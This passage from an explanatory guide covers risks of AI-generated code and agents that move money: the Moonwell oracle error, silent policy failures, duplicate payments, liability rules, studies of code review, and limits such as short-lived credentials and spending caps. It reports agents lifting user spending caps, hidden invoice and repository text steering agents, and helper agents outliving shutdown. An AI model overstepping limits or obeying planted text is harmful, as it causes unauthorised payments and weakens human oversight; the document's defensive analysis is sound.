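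For those actions, the approver needs to see the effect in plain language. A manager would learn almost nothing from "Run update_permissions", but she would understand what she was allowing if the request read "Give Priya permission to read and export all customer addresses until Friday". The gate should then check that the request matches exactly what she saw. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying actions by their likely impact and whether anyone can reverse them. By that standard, the kettle shop might let its agent add an internal note without approval, but not export the customer list. If the manager receives three such requests a week instead of 50 a day, she is more likely to read them.

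## What can go wrong when generated code moves money?

Code that moves money can get the amount wrong, pay the same bill twice, or make a payment that passes every technical check but that nobody authorised. In February 2026, a wrong figure left the cryptocurrency lender Moonwell with about $1.78 million in unpaid loans after it installed code that listed Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author.

### Moonwell and the missing multiplication

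Moonwell is a lending protocol, a set of programs on a blockchain that make loans without a bank. A borrower deposits one cryptocurrency as collateral and borrows another. The protocol checks whether the collateral still covers the loan using prices from an oracle, a component that supplies outside data.

One kind of collateral that Moonwell accepts is cbETH, a token that stands for ether (ETH) which its owner has locked up to earn rewards. The rewards accumulate, so one cbETH had come to be worth about 1.12 ETH. To get a price in dollars, the code has to multiply that ratio by the dollar price of ETH, which was roughly $1,960 if cbETH was worth $2,200:

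```
Correct price:     1.12 × $1,960 = about $2,200
Installed price:   1.12          = $1.12
```

Moonwell's own report, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, confirms that the oracle used only the ratio. Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous but detailed account, states that the change took effect on 15 February at 6:01 pm UTC.

Suppose a borrower had deposited 10 cbETH, worth $22,000, and borrowed $10,000. The oracle now valued her collateral at $11.20. When collateral no longer covers a loan, a lending protocol lets anyone repay part of the debt and take collateral of about the same value. This is called liquidation, and it normally protects the lender when prices fall. Automated programs constantly look for such loans, and one could now repay about $11 and take all 10 cbETH.

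The borrower has lost $22,000 of collateral but still has the $10,000 she borrowed, so she is $12,000 worse off. She still owes about $9,989, but with no collateral at stake she has little reason to repay it, which leaves Moonwell with bad debt. The liquidator's profit, about $21,989, equals the borrower's loss plus Moonwell's.

Liquidators took 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million at the true price and about $1,230 at the reported price. Other users exploited the low reported price by borrowing cbETH against far too little collateral. Rekt describes them as a smaller group, but $1.03 million of the bad debt was in cbETH, so they may have caused more than half of the total bad debt.

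Nobody had to break into Moonwell or plant any text. The programs followed the protocol's rules, and the harm was real.

### Four minutes to notice, five days to correct

Moonwell's risk manager, Anthias Labs, noticed the wrong price within four minutes and cut the cbETH borrowing limit to almost zero. That prevented new cbETH loans, but liquidators could still use the price against existing borrowers.

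To correct the price, Moonwell had to hold a vote of its token holders and then wait out a timelock, a compulsory delay before an approved change takes effect. Together these took five days, and Moonwell says nobody could bypass them. The delay gives users time to react if someone pushes through a hostile change, but Moonwell's process had no faster route for a repair.

It isn't clear how much money a faster route would have saved. Rekt says in one place that liquidators had taken all 1,096 cbETH before Anthias Labs acted, and in another that liquidations continued afterwards. Moonwell's recovery proposal covers liquidations up to 18 February, which supports the second version, but the bots probably took the largest positions first.

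The proposal put the losses of 181 borrowers at about $2.68 million. That is more than the seized cbETH was worth at $2,200, so the figure may include other losses or use a different price. According to MEXC's *Moonwell Proposes $2.68M Recovery Plan After cbETH Liquidation Incident Harms 181 Borrowers* (2026), Moonwell would repay about $310,000 immediately and the rest from future income over 12 months. The repayment depended on another vote (The Cryptonomist, 2026).

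### Did Claude write the mistake?

On 17 February, the security auditor Pashov posted that "Claude Opus 4.6 wrote vulnerable code", as quoted by ForkLog. He later softened this, saying that even senior developers could have made the same mistake, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. He still criticised Moonwell's testing.

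The evidence for his first statement is a line in the commit message that names Claude as co-author. According to Rekt, Claude improved the handling of negative prices, added a way to avoid installing the same component twice, removed an unused import and made a test stricter. None of these changes sets the price of cbETH, yet the same article says the AI made the error. As with Snowflake's workflow, a co-author label doesn't show who wrote a particular line. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) also attributes the loss to code that Claude co-authored, but that summary is AI-generated, so it adds little confirmation.

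The faulty line passed several checks, whoever wrote it. GitHub's Copilot reviewed all four changed files and left four comments, human reviewers approved the change, and 99.1% of the votes were in favour. Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy, which makes trading software, pointed out that no test checked whether the resulting price was plausible.

Moonwell had acted on an absurd price before. In November 2025, its oracle reported that one token of wrsETH, another form of ether, was worth about 1.65 million ETH, or $5.8 billion. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* reports that an attacker began borrowing against the token within 30 seconds, leaving Moonwell with almost $3.7 million of bad debt. Rekt attributes both failures to the same missing multiplication, but Protos traces the November one to a hack of another service that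 disrupted the market for the token. In both cases, Moonwell's programs accepted a price that a simple range check would have rejected. The November loss was about twice as large, and nobody has blamed AI for it.

### What does this mean for a company's payments?

Moonwell is a poor guide to how much an ordinary company would lose, or how fast. The kettle shop can switch off its refund code without holding a vote, and its bank may be able to stop or recall a payment. The shop's code is also private, and no bots are set up to seize its customers' property.

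Suppose a shop receives an invoice for 300,000 yen from a Japanese kettle supplier. At 150 yen to the dollar, the shop owes $2,000, but if the generated code leaves out the exchange rate, it sends the bank a payment request for $300,000.

A wrong price on the shop's website is an even closer parallel, because Moonwell's code published a number that other people's programs acted on, rather than sending the money itself. If the shop's code lists a $40 kettle at 40 cents, bargain hunters may order hundreds before an employee sees the page.

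An agent can also get an amount badly wrong with no known fault in its code. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how a stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320 in cryptocurrency. The agent sent all of its roughly 52 million tokens, which its operator estimated were worth about $450,000. Reports described this as an error rather than an attack. A limit on the size of each payment would have stopped the transfer whatever the cause.

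### A payment within every limit

A payment limit can't stop an unauthorized payment if the amount is within the limit. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent renews a document-signing subscription. Every technical check passes, but permission for each part of the payment doesn't give the agent permission to commit the business to the renewal.

OpenAI's solution is to let routine invoices through and require separate approval for a new commitment, so the software must be able to tell the two apart. An employee would compare the invoice with the purchase order. Generated code could do the same and refuse any payment without a matching order or contract. This check would stop the renewal, but it would also stop some legitimate bills, since many companies never raise a purchase order for small subscriptions. Someone would have to review those bills.

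A spending limit helps only if the agent can't change it. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten frontier models, and nine lifted spending caps set by users, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

### Silent failures

A silent failure occurs when a valid request succeeds but breaks a business rule. Suppose the kettle shop gives refunds only within 30 days, but its refund function checks only that the order exists. A refund on day 45 goes through without an error message, the log records a success, and the agent tells the customer that everything is in order.

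*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) is the original study of this problem in agents. It uses the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a public test in which an agent deals with simulated customers. The agent receives the airline's policy as text, but the booking tools don't enforce all of it. For instance, the cancellation tool may check that a reservation exists and then cancel it, even if the fare doesn't allow cancellation.

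The main experiment used gpt-4o-mini, a small, older model. It completed 29.6% of 250 runs correctly. In 78% of the failures, the booking database ended up wrong even though no tool had reported an error.

Some of those 78% of failures may not involve a broken rule, because the database is also wrong when the agent leaves out a change it should have made. *MANTRA* (2026), which tests whether agents follow written policies, found that skipped steps made up 58% of compliance failures and forbidden steps 20%. The agents mostly skipped lookups, such as reading the details of an order. In a refund process, skipping that lookup could lead directly to a forbidden payment, because the agent would be acting without the order's date.

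Reddy and colleagues put four checks in front of the booking tools to see how much rule-breaking mattered. Each check was ordinary code that compared a proposed change with the booking records and blocked the change if it broke a particular rule.

| Model | Runs without and with checks | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 each | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeated | 750 each | 30.8% | 43.1% |
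| gpt-5.2 | 250 each | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The repeat makes the gain for gpt-4o-mini fairly reliable, at least on these 50 tasks. The gpt-5.2 result is less certain because nobody repeated it and its plausible range extends almost to zero. Both models are well behind those of December 2026, so the failure rates are out of date. But better models do not change what the cancellation tool accepts, and a company that relies on the model to apply a rule will still get no warning when the model fails to apply it.

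Blocking a forbidden action also doesn't complete the customer's task. In one case the agent kept getting the same refusal and never found a permitted alternative.

In another task, a customer lied to get a cancellation that the policy didn't allow. Without the checks, the agents handled this correctly in at most one run out of 16. With the checks, they succeeded in all 16, because the check used the date in the booking record instead of the customer's claim. A refund function could likewise read the delivery date from the courier's record, so a customer couldn't get around the 30-day rule by claiming that the kettle arrived yesterday.

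The rules also have to be right. In an audit, all 161 of the cancellation check's blocks were correct, and that check accounted for almost all of the improvement. The baggage check made 42 blocks, and 40 of those were mistakes. In a live business, each mistake would wrongly refuse a customer.

The study was a simulation, so no airline lost money, and it did not examine AI-generated code. However, a model asked for "a function that refunds an order" may well write one like the airline's cancellation tool, which carries out any properly formed request. Extra checks brought no improvement in the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools themselves enforced many of the rules.

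### Paying twice

Duplicate payments often start with a lost reply. For example, a shop's code requests a $40 refund and the payment system sends the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The code would also receive no confirmation if the request had never reached the payment system. Trying again may therefore send the customer a total of $80, but never trying again would leave customers without a refund whenever the request itself was lost.

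The standard solution is an idempotency key, an identifier that the shop attaches to each intended payment. The payment system saves the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the system returns the saved result instead of sending the money again.

An idempotency key prevents duplicate refunds only if every attempt at the same refund uses the same key. Generated code that creates a new key for each attempt looks correct and passes a simple test, but the payment system will treat the second attempt as a separate refund. Even if the function handles its own retries properly, it may report a timeout, and an agent may then start the whole refund again with a new key. It is safer for the shop's software to take the key from its record of the refund, where the agent can't alter it. A workflow that reruns a whole step after a pause, as LangGraph does, needs the same protection.

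Two copies of a program can also process one invoice at the same moment. Each looks for an earlier payment, finds none and pays. To prevent this, the program has to check for a payment and reserve the invoice in one indivisible step. An idempotency key won't prevent a double payment if a supplier sends the same bill twice under different invoice numbers, so the code should also compare the supplier, amount and order.

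Current models do not reliably spot repeated bills. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, some of whom set traps. Nine models fell for a trap at least once, and repeat charges and prices above the seller's list price accounted for 79% of those cases. Three models passed 79 of the 80 tasks. The benchmark tested how models handle dishonest sellers, so it provides little evidence of how often a timeout with an honest seller leads to a second payment.

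### Who bears the loss?

If a company's own code or agent pays the wrong amount, the company will usually bear the loss unless it can recover the money. OpenAI's guide says that whoever deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome, though OpenAI has an interest in that position because it sells the models. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) notes that existing US law does not allow anyone to hold the agent itself legally responsible.

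Fraud is more complicated because a bank may have to refund the victim. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published by the British security think tank RUSI on 2 December 2026, works through a hypothetical case under UK law. A very small business lets an agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that changes the bank details, and the agent pays. The hidden text in the real invoice emails of October 2026 was only a request to forward the email.

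The business has two possible routes to a refund. One covers payments that the customer did not authorise. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it, and regulation 67 allows consent in advance. The bank can argue that the owner consented when she allowed the agent to pay invoices. She can answer that she consented to paying her suppliers, not to payments prompted by a fraudster's hidden text. RUSI concludes that the rules don't make clear which of these she consented to.

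The other route is for authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse victims up to £85,000 within five days, according to Sakharova in *The PSR’s new fraud refund rules*. But guidance from the Payment Systems Regulator, which RUSI quotes, refers to conduct that manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer". In this case the fraudster deceived software, which the rules don't address. The owner could therefore get no refund by either route, because the first excludes authorised payments and the second may require that a person was deceived.

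A larger company has less protection because the second scheme covers only consumers, charities and microenterprises. Neither route is designed for honest mistakes. If the shop's code fails to convert yen into dollars, there is no fraudster and the bank has received a valid request from the shop's own system, so it will probably treat the payment as authorised. The shop would then have to ask the supplier to return the $298,000.

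Disputes will also depend on what each side can prove. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the information each party to a transaction received. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) notes that these records don't help a user whose agent buys something she never approved. The owner in RUSI's example would have a better argument if she had recorded in advance that the agent could pay only named suppliers, using verified bank details.

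Asking her to confirm each payment would give the bank clearer evidence of consent. UK and EU rules require strong authentication for electronic payments that a user starts, generally with two independent proofs of identity such as a password and a fingerprint. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, warns that agents make this requirement harder to apply. If the agent can supply both proofs, they no longer show that a person agreed, but if the owner must supply them for every invoice, the agent saves her much less work.

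Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework that covers agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). It also published guidance in November, as summarised in Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). Under the guidance, firms whose agents move money must work out which of their activities need the regulator's authorisation, and so whether they may offer such agents. A week later, RUSI still considered it unsettled who pays when an agent sends money to a fraudster.

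## How much do review and testing catch before release?

Each check before release catches some flaws but misses a substantial share, and most checks look for known kinds of security weakness rather than broken business rules. In 2026 studies, the best prompts reduced the total severity of flaws by about 60%, and extra training reduced it by about 80%. The best AI reviewers found roughly three-quarters of known flaws in code changes. These figures come from different tests, so a team can't combine them to estimate how much would get through.

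### Asking for secure code

The easiest step is to tell the model to write secure code. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of prompting for secure code against fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, completed ten partly written programs in four languages. Each program invited a particular weakness, such as SQL injection. The researchers scanned 9,600 samples and scored each weakness by severity.

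| Method | What the model received | Reduction in total severity | Reduction in samples with a weakness | Cases that gained a new kind of weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative examples | Insecure code, with an instruction not to write anything like it | 20% | 12% | 20% |
| General instructions | A list of good practices, such as validating input | 44% | 36% | 23% |
| Model-written instructions | A security prompt that the model had written itself | 60% | 46% | 20% |
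| Fine-tuning | Training on secure examples | 80% | 65% | 11% |

These averages across models don't show how many weaknesses remained. A weakness appeared in 90% of GPT-4.1's original JavaScript samples. Fine-tuning reduced that share by 64%, so about a third of the samples still had one. The methods worked best on SQL injection, but none of the prompts reduced improper input validation by more than half.

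The 80% figure is probably too high for other code, because the training examples covered the same ten programs as the test. The benefit mostly persisted on three new programs with the same types of weakness, but it varied, falling from 79% to 61% for DeepSeek's model in Java and rising from 74% to 83% for GPT-4.1 in Python. Fine-tuning may not be an option, since OpenAI did not offer it for GPT-5.

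More secure code sometimes worked less well. GPT-5's pass rate on functional tests fell from 96% to 83% for Python with general instructions, and from 97% to 77% for JavaScript with negative examples. Java pass rates changed less. Another model wrote the tests, so some failures may be due to errors in the tests.

A model can also ignore security instructions in its prompt. Koul, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *The VibeSec Reckoning*, describe two near misses at the consultancy Thoughtworks, where a team was preparing an AI-built video tool for wider use. An AI assistant recommended making the tool's file storage public and, when challenged, said that every company does it. The team also found a service account whose role let it create access tokens for databases and other resources the task didn't need. No attacker was involved, and the team caught both problems before they did any harm.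 Koul and colleagues still recommend giving the model security rules at the start of every session, but they want automatic checks to block the release if the code breaks those rules.

### Scanning, repairing and scanning again

A code scanner can provide such a block. It is fast and gives the same answer every time, but a missing check often leaves no pattern for the scanner to match, as *SPLASH* (2026) points out. Scanners also differ in what they flag. When Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues ran a second scanner over their samples, the average overlap between the two sets of findings was 0.67, where 1 would mean complete agreement.

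Surikov built a pipeline that uses scanners to find flaws and guide repairs. A Claude model writes a program, two scanners check it, and the same model reviews it separately. The pipeline adds background on each weakness the model reports in its review, such as past examples and advice for Python. The model then rewrites the program, and the scanners check it again.

Across four Claude models, this reduced the average number of scanner findings by 42%, or by 57% when the model also received the scanners' original findings. The extra reduction is hard to interpret because the same scanners were used to produce those findings and to evaluate the result. The model may have fixed what the scanners detect without making the program safer to the same degree.

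Between 15% and 22% of repairs introduced at least one new kind of finding, which is a good reason to scan again after every repair. Even with the fuller hints, only 65% to 75% of programs ended with no findings, depending on the model. Surikov did not measure how many findings were false alarms or test whether the repaired programs still worked, so a program that lost a feature along with its flaw would have counted as a success.

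Some mistakes are outside the program's code. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code inside a package that users download. Xie (2026), in *VibeGuard*, blames a misconfigured packaging rule, made worse by a known bug in a build tool. Xie describes Claude Code as largely AI-written, but that doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote the packaging rule.

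VibeGuard scans a package just before publication for exposed source code, stored passwords and keys, private files, unsafe packaging settings and risky outside packages. It blocks publication if it finds too many problems. Xie tested it on eight artificial projects, seven with planted faults. VibeGuard found every type of planted fault, with 17 correct detections and two false alarms. It blocked all seven faulty projects and passed the clean one. But Xie designed both the tool and the test, and expects real projects to be harder. VibeGuard also doesn't examine what the program does, so it would pass a refund function that pays the wrong amount.

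### Review by a second model

An AI reviewer can look for flaws that have no fixed pattern. It reads a proposed change, opens related files and reports what could go wrong. Non-programmers may have no other reviewer. Kahn and Hastings used Claude Code to check their office scripts because someone who writes a script with a chatbot will probably use one to review it too.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real code changes that had introduced, or in a few cases failed to remove, a security flaw. The changes came from nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. A model got credit only if it explained the cause of the flaw. Grok 4.6 found 78% of the flaws, GPT-6 Sol 76%, Claude Opus 5.5 74%, and the weakest model 33%. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged the answers, including its own, but using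 a different judge changed only seven of its 265 results.

Even with the best models, a developer who read only the first item in each report would have learned of roughly half the flaws. In 68% of misses, the reviewer reported a problem in the right file but gave the wrong explanation, which could lead a developer to fix something else. On average, reviewers detected about half of the logic errors and nearly three-quarters of the memory errors.

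Newer models are better at finding flaws. GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. Specialised security tools had mixed results. OpenAI's tool lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because reviews using it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's tool raised Opus 5.5's rate by 7.7 points, at about ten times the typical cost.

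*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) reported lower detection rates on 40 changes at Airbnb that had introduced confirmed flaws. GPT-5.5 found 52% of the flaws, or 57% after an attempt to improve its prompt, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found about 32% and Claude Opus 4.7 about 18%. These models are older than the leaders in Yang and colleagues' test, and they were instructed not to report theoretical problems. The flaws may also have been unusually hard to spot, because all of them had reached production before someone reported them.

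For a company that automates refunds, the most worrying result is that Opus 4.7 opened no files and reported nothing for 12 of the 40 changes. Most of these were tiny edits, such as a changed parameter or a new setting. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri say authorisation flaws most often slip in through such edits. When the models instead had broader instructions and audited listed files in the existing code, they found 37% to 71% of 49 known flaws.

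Neither study measured false alarms, because a finding that doesn't match the known flaw may be another real one, but false alarms can be a serious problem in practice. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the software project curl permanently closed its bug bounty after AI-generated reports pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. In the paper's own work, more than 80 agents, including some told to disprove the finding, unanimously endorsed a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL, which a single practical test refuted.

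Agreement among reviewers is weak evidence that code is safe if they all make the same mistake. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human reviewers, but acknowledges that a model may overlook the same kinds of flaw that it tends to write, and recommends using several different models. In Yang and colleagues' test, the best three models together found about nine in ten flaws, and all eight together still missed 23.

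### Can human reviewers keep pace?

A human reviewer may know things that are not in the code, such as who should approve a refund. But reviewers have limited time, and AI has greatly increased the amount of code there is to review.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. Ten months later, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21 to 44 a month. AI adoption by individual developers explains about a 1.5-fold increase. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the rest was due to AI.

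The number of reviewers grew more slowly than the number of pull requests, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company relied increasingly on automated review:

| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that this measure could miss defects and incidents.

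Reversals are an especially weak measure of security. Developers reverse a change when they notice that it has caused trouble, but a page with no access check works normally for honest customers, so the flaw can go unnoticed. Yang and colleagues note that a vulnerability missed at review can persist for years, far longer than most of this company's AI-written code had existed. When someone does find a flaw, the developer may fix it with a new change instead of reversing the old one. The researchers found no extra bug fixes in the two weeks after AI-written changes, but two weeks is too short to rule out hidden flaws.

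The percentage of pull requests that are reversed can also fall while the number of bad changes rises. Reversals per developer increased 1.4 times, but the percentage fell because pull requests per developer increased 1.8 times.

So human review did not keep pace at this company, if that means a person looking at nearly every change. It may have kept pace elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects at 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. The rate was below 30% for "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once.

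Koul and colleagues cite a survey by the security vendor ProjectDiscovery in which 62% of security teams said that keeping up with AI-generated code was getting harder. This supports the claim of growing pressure but doesn't show that more flaws are getting through. The study by He and colleagues didn't measure security flaws, and none of these studies compared human and AI reviewers on the same flaws. It is therefore unclear how much security, if any, the company lost when it replaced some human reviews with automated ones.

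He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. The kettle shop might release a new page layout after automated checks alone, but require a person to read any change to refund limits or permissions. The size of a change is a poor basis for this decision, because a one-line change can remove a limit.

### Four faults, six checks

Four faults from earlier cases show why a team needs more than one kind of check. Snowflake's workflow pasted an issue's title into a command, and its condition for excluding a bot was always true. In the approval experiment, the software granted access while the request was pending. Moonwell's code left out the multiplication needed to convert a price into dollars.

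| Check | Title pasted into a command | Condition that is always true | Access granted before approval | Missing price conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security prompt | Makes it less likely | Little help | Helps if it states the rule | Little help |
| Fine-tuning for security | Makes it less likely | Little help | Little help | Little help |
| Code scanner | Good chance | Only with a specific rule | Unlikely | Unlikely |
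| Second model | Good chance | Possible if it knows when the author field is blank | Possible if it has the approval policy | Possible if it knows the price should be in dollars |
| Human reviewer | Good chance | Possible with the same knowledge | Possible with the same policy | Possible with the same knowledge |
| Test of the running workflow | Yes, if the test title contains special characters | Yes, if the excluded bot opens the test issue | Yes, if the test leaves a request pending | Yes, if the tester knows the right price |

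These ratings are inferences from how each check works, since none of the studies tried all six on the same faults. The real cases fit them reasonably well. An AI agent found the pasted title in Snowflake's workflow, but only after release. Both an AI reviewer and human reviewers failed to catch Moonwell's missing conversion.

The last two faults are hard to find by reading because the code is valid. Granting access immediately is a mistake only because the company's policy requires approval first, and returning 1.12 is a mistake only because the lending program expects dollars. A reviewer who doesn't know those facts has little reason to object. A business rule test encodes each requirement as an expected result, then runs the workflow to check whether the output matches.

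For the approval rule, a tester could do the following in a copy of the system with invented customers:

1. Create an employee who can't open customer records, and ask the workflow to give her access.
2. Leave the request pending until the workflow has finished. Log in as the employee and confirm that the records are still closed.
3. Reject the request and confirm that they remain closed.
4. Submit a new request, have an authorised manager approve it, and confirm that the records now open.

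The software in the experiment would fail at the second step. The fourth step is necessary because a workflow that never grants access would pass the first three. The tester should try to open the records instead of relying on the log, which looked correct in the experiment.

A test for the price needs only two calculations:

1. Set one cbETH to 1.12 ETH and one ETH to $1,960. The function must return $2,195.20.
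2. Reduce the price of ETH to $980 and leave the ratio alone. The result must fall by half, to $1,097.60.

Moonwell's faulty code would have returned 1.12 in both calculations. The second calculation also protects against a careless tester who runs the code, sees 1.12 and records it as the expected answer. The wrong price would then pass the first calculation but fail the second, because it wouldn't halve.

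The 2026 studies of scanning and review don't measure how many faults such tests catch. A test can catch only violations of the rules its writer thought to include, so someone who knows the business should choose the expected results. If a model wrote both the code and the test from the approval experiment's vague specification, the test might check only that an approval request existed, and the faulty workflow would pass.

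## What limits the damage when a flaw gets through?

Once a flaw has passed every check before release, the damage depends mainly on what the live systems will accept. For example, a payment system that rejects refunds above $200 will reject them whether the cause is faulty code, a malicious ticket or a mistaken agent.

The kettle shop could also write the $200 rule into the agent's instructions. The model would read the rule along with the ticket and usually follow it, but it might misread the rule, or a planted message might lead it to ignore the rule. The instructions also have no effect on the function that converts dollars to cents twice, so it would still turn a permitted $40 refund into a request for $4,000. The limit in the payment system stops the wrong payment in all three cases.

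In a similar hypothetical example from OpenAI, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the code repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. The repository's rules should block both changes, and the agent's credential should let it propose a fix but not merge one. The agent may still waste time or suggest something harmful, but the change doesn't reach production.

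Instructions are still useful, because the payment system can't check whether a kettle is cracked. A second model that reviews each action and recommends escalating the doubtful ones is useful for the same reason. OpenAI calls such reviews advisory checks and says they should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

### Reach, blast radius and completed effect

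OpenAI's August 2026 guide defines three terms for how much harm an agent could do. The reachable surface is everything the agent can read, change or contact. The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible under enforced controls. The maximum completed effect is the worst the agent can do before the next independent decision.

Suppose the shop's agent can read every order, issue refunds of up to $200 and draft emails, which an employee checks and sends. Its reachable surface is broad because it includes every customer's address and purchases. Unless the shop also caps total refunds, the agent's maximum completed effect is far more than $200, because it could empty the refund account $200 at a time without anyone's approval. The effective blast radius includes that loss and others, such as the leak of a customer's address to a stranger when the employee sends a draft without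 reading it.

Requiring approval for outgoing email reduces the blast radius but not the reachable surface. OpenAI points out that approving the message doesn't undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or prevent a leak through another permitted route. The shop could reduce the reachable surface by showing the agent only the order named in the ticket.

What the code can reach may also grow without anyone at the company changing anything. An update may let a connector that could only read records write them too. OpenAI recommends keeping new actions switched off until the connector's owner has reviewed them.

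### What each limit contains

| Limit | Failure it contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credential for one task | Use of a stolen or forgotten key | Misuse within the task, before the key expires |
| Authorisation at the receiving system | A request that the user or task doesn't permit | A permitted request made for the wrong reason |
| Spending and rate limits | One huge payment, or a rapid series of them | Wrong payments small enough to stay below the limits |
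| Reversible deletion | Accidental or malicious deletion | Disruption until recovery, late discovery, and leaks |
| Restricted outbound connections | Data sent to an unknown destination | Data sent through a permitted channel |
| Isolated code execution | Generated code that damages its host or nearby files | Harm through the tools and keys that the code may use |
| Logs that tie an action to its authoriser | Further harm, if staff read them in time | The first harmful action |

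To issue a short-lived credential, a company's software first creates a token that records who started the task, which agent is doing it and what it is for. The agent's software exchanges this token for narrower ones, each of which allows one kind of action on one system and soon expires. A credential manager keeps any long-lived keys out of the model's input, so the model can't reveal or reuse them. If the token for changing PocketOS's web addresses had expired after that job, it would have been useless by the time the agent found it.

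Expiry matters in an emergency too, because stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate steps. OpenAI warns that a token may still work after its task has ended, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes helper agents that keep running after someone has shut down the agent that launched them. It suggests passing every shutdown order down the chain and giving each helper a time limit.

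Authorisation at the receiving system also matters when agents work together. Suppose the shop's chat agent has no permission to issue refunds but can ask the refund agent for one. The refund agent may treat the request as legitimate because it came from inside the company. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing the authority at each handover and checking it again at every privileged action, because a request from another agent doesn't prove that anyone authorised it. The payment system would then check the original user's permissions instead of the refund agent's. This still wouldn't stop a mistaken refund for a user who has permission.

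Restricting outbound connections only by type can leave a large gap. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits outgoing email, which a manipulated agent can use to send private data in a plausible message. The restriction should therefore cover recipients as well. OpenAI recommends testing tools in combination, since a tool that reads customer records and a tool that sends messages may each look safe alone but together make a leak possible.

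Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* classifies payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. A company can make deletion reversible by keeping the deleted data for a while, as Railway now does. For payments and messages, the nearest equivalent is a delay before they are sent, which helps only if someone notices the mistake in that time. The agent's credential also must not allow it to shorten the delay or erase the deleted data that the company has kept.

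Logs limit damage only if someone acts on them. They are less useful if several agents share an account, or if one agent serves several employees and nobody records whose task it was doing. Reid and colleagues suggest giving each running copy of an agent its own identity, linked to a named owner. Partnership on AI wants automatic monitors that can halt an agent while it works. It acknowledges that these may cost about as much as the agent itself, and that badly tuned ones can overwhelm staff with alerts or miss serious failures.

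### A spending limit in numbers

In a hypothetical example, a company lets an agent pay up to 20 invoices an hour, each for no more than $5,000. A fault or an attacker causes wrong payments at the full rate, and an employee notices after two hours.

```
Limit per payment and per hour:   $5,000 × 20 × 2 = $200,000
With a daily total of $25,000:    $5,000 × 5      =  $25,000
```

The limit on the daily total stops the payments after the fifth, within the first 15 minutes. The refused sixth payment can also trigger an alert, so the employee may notice in less than two hours.

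The lower limit causes no delay as long as the company's genuine payments stay below $25,000 a day. Suppose three invoices of $5,000 normally fall due each working day, but 12 fall due at the end of the month. If the company pays the oldest first, five of the 12 go out on time, five are one working day late, and two are two days late. Some invoices from the next few days also wait a day, and the backlog clears on the fifth day.

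A manager could avoid this delay by approving the other seven invoices on the day they fall due. If the normal daily total were above $25,000, the queue would keep growing, and the company would need either a higher limit or regular approvals. OpenAI warns that controls which interfere with legitimate work can push staff towards tools with less oversight, so a limit that is too low can also weaken security.

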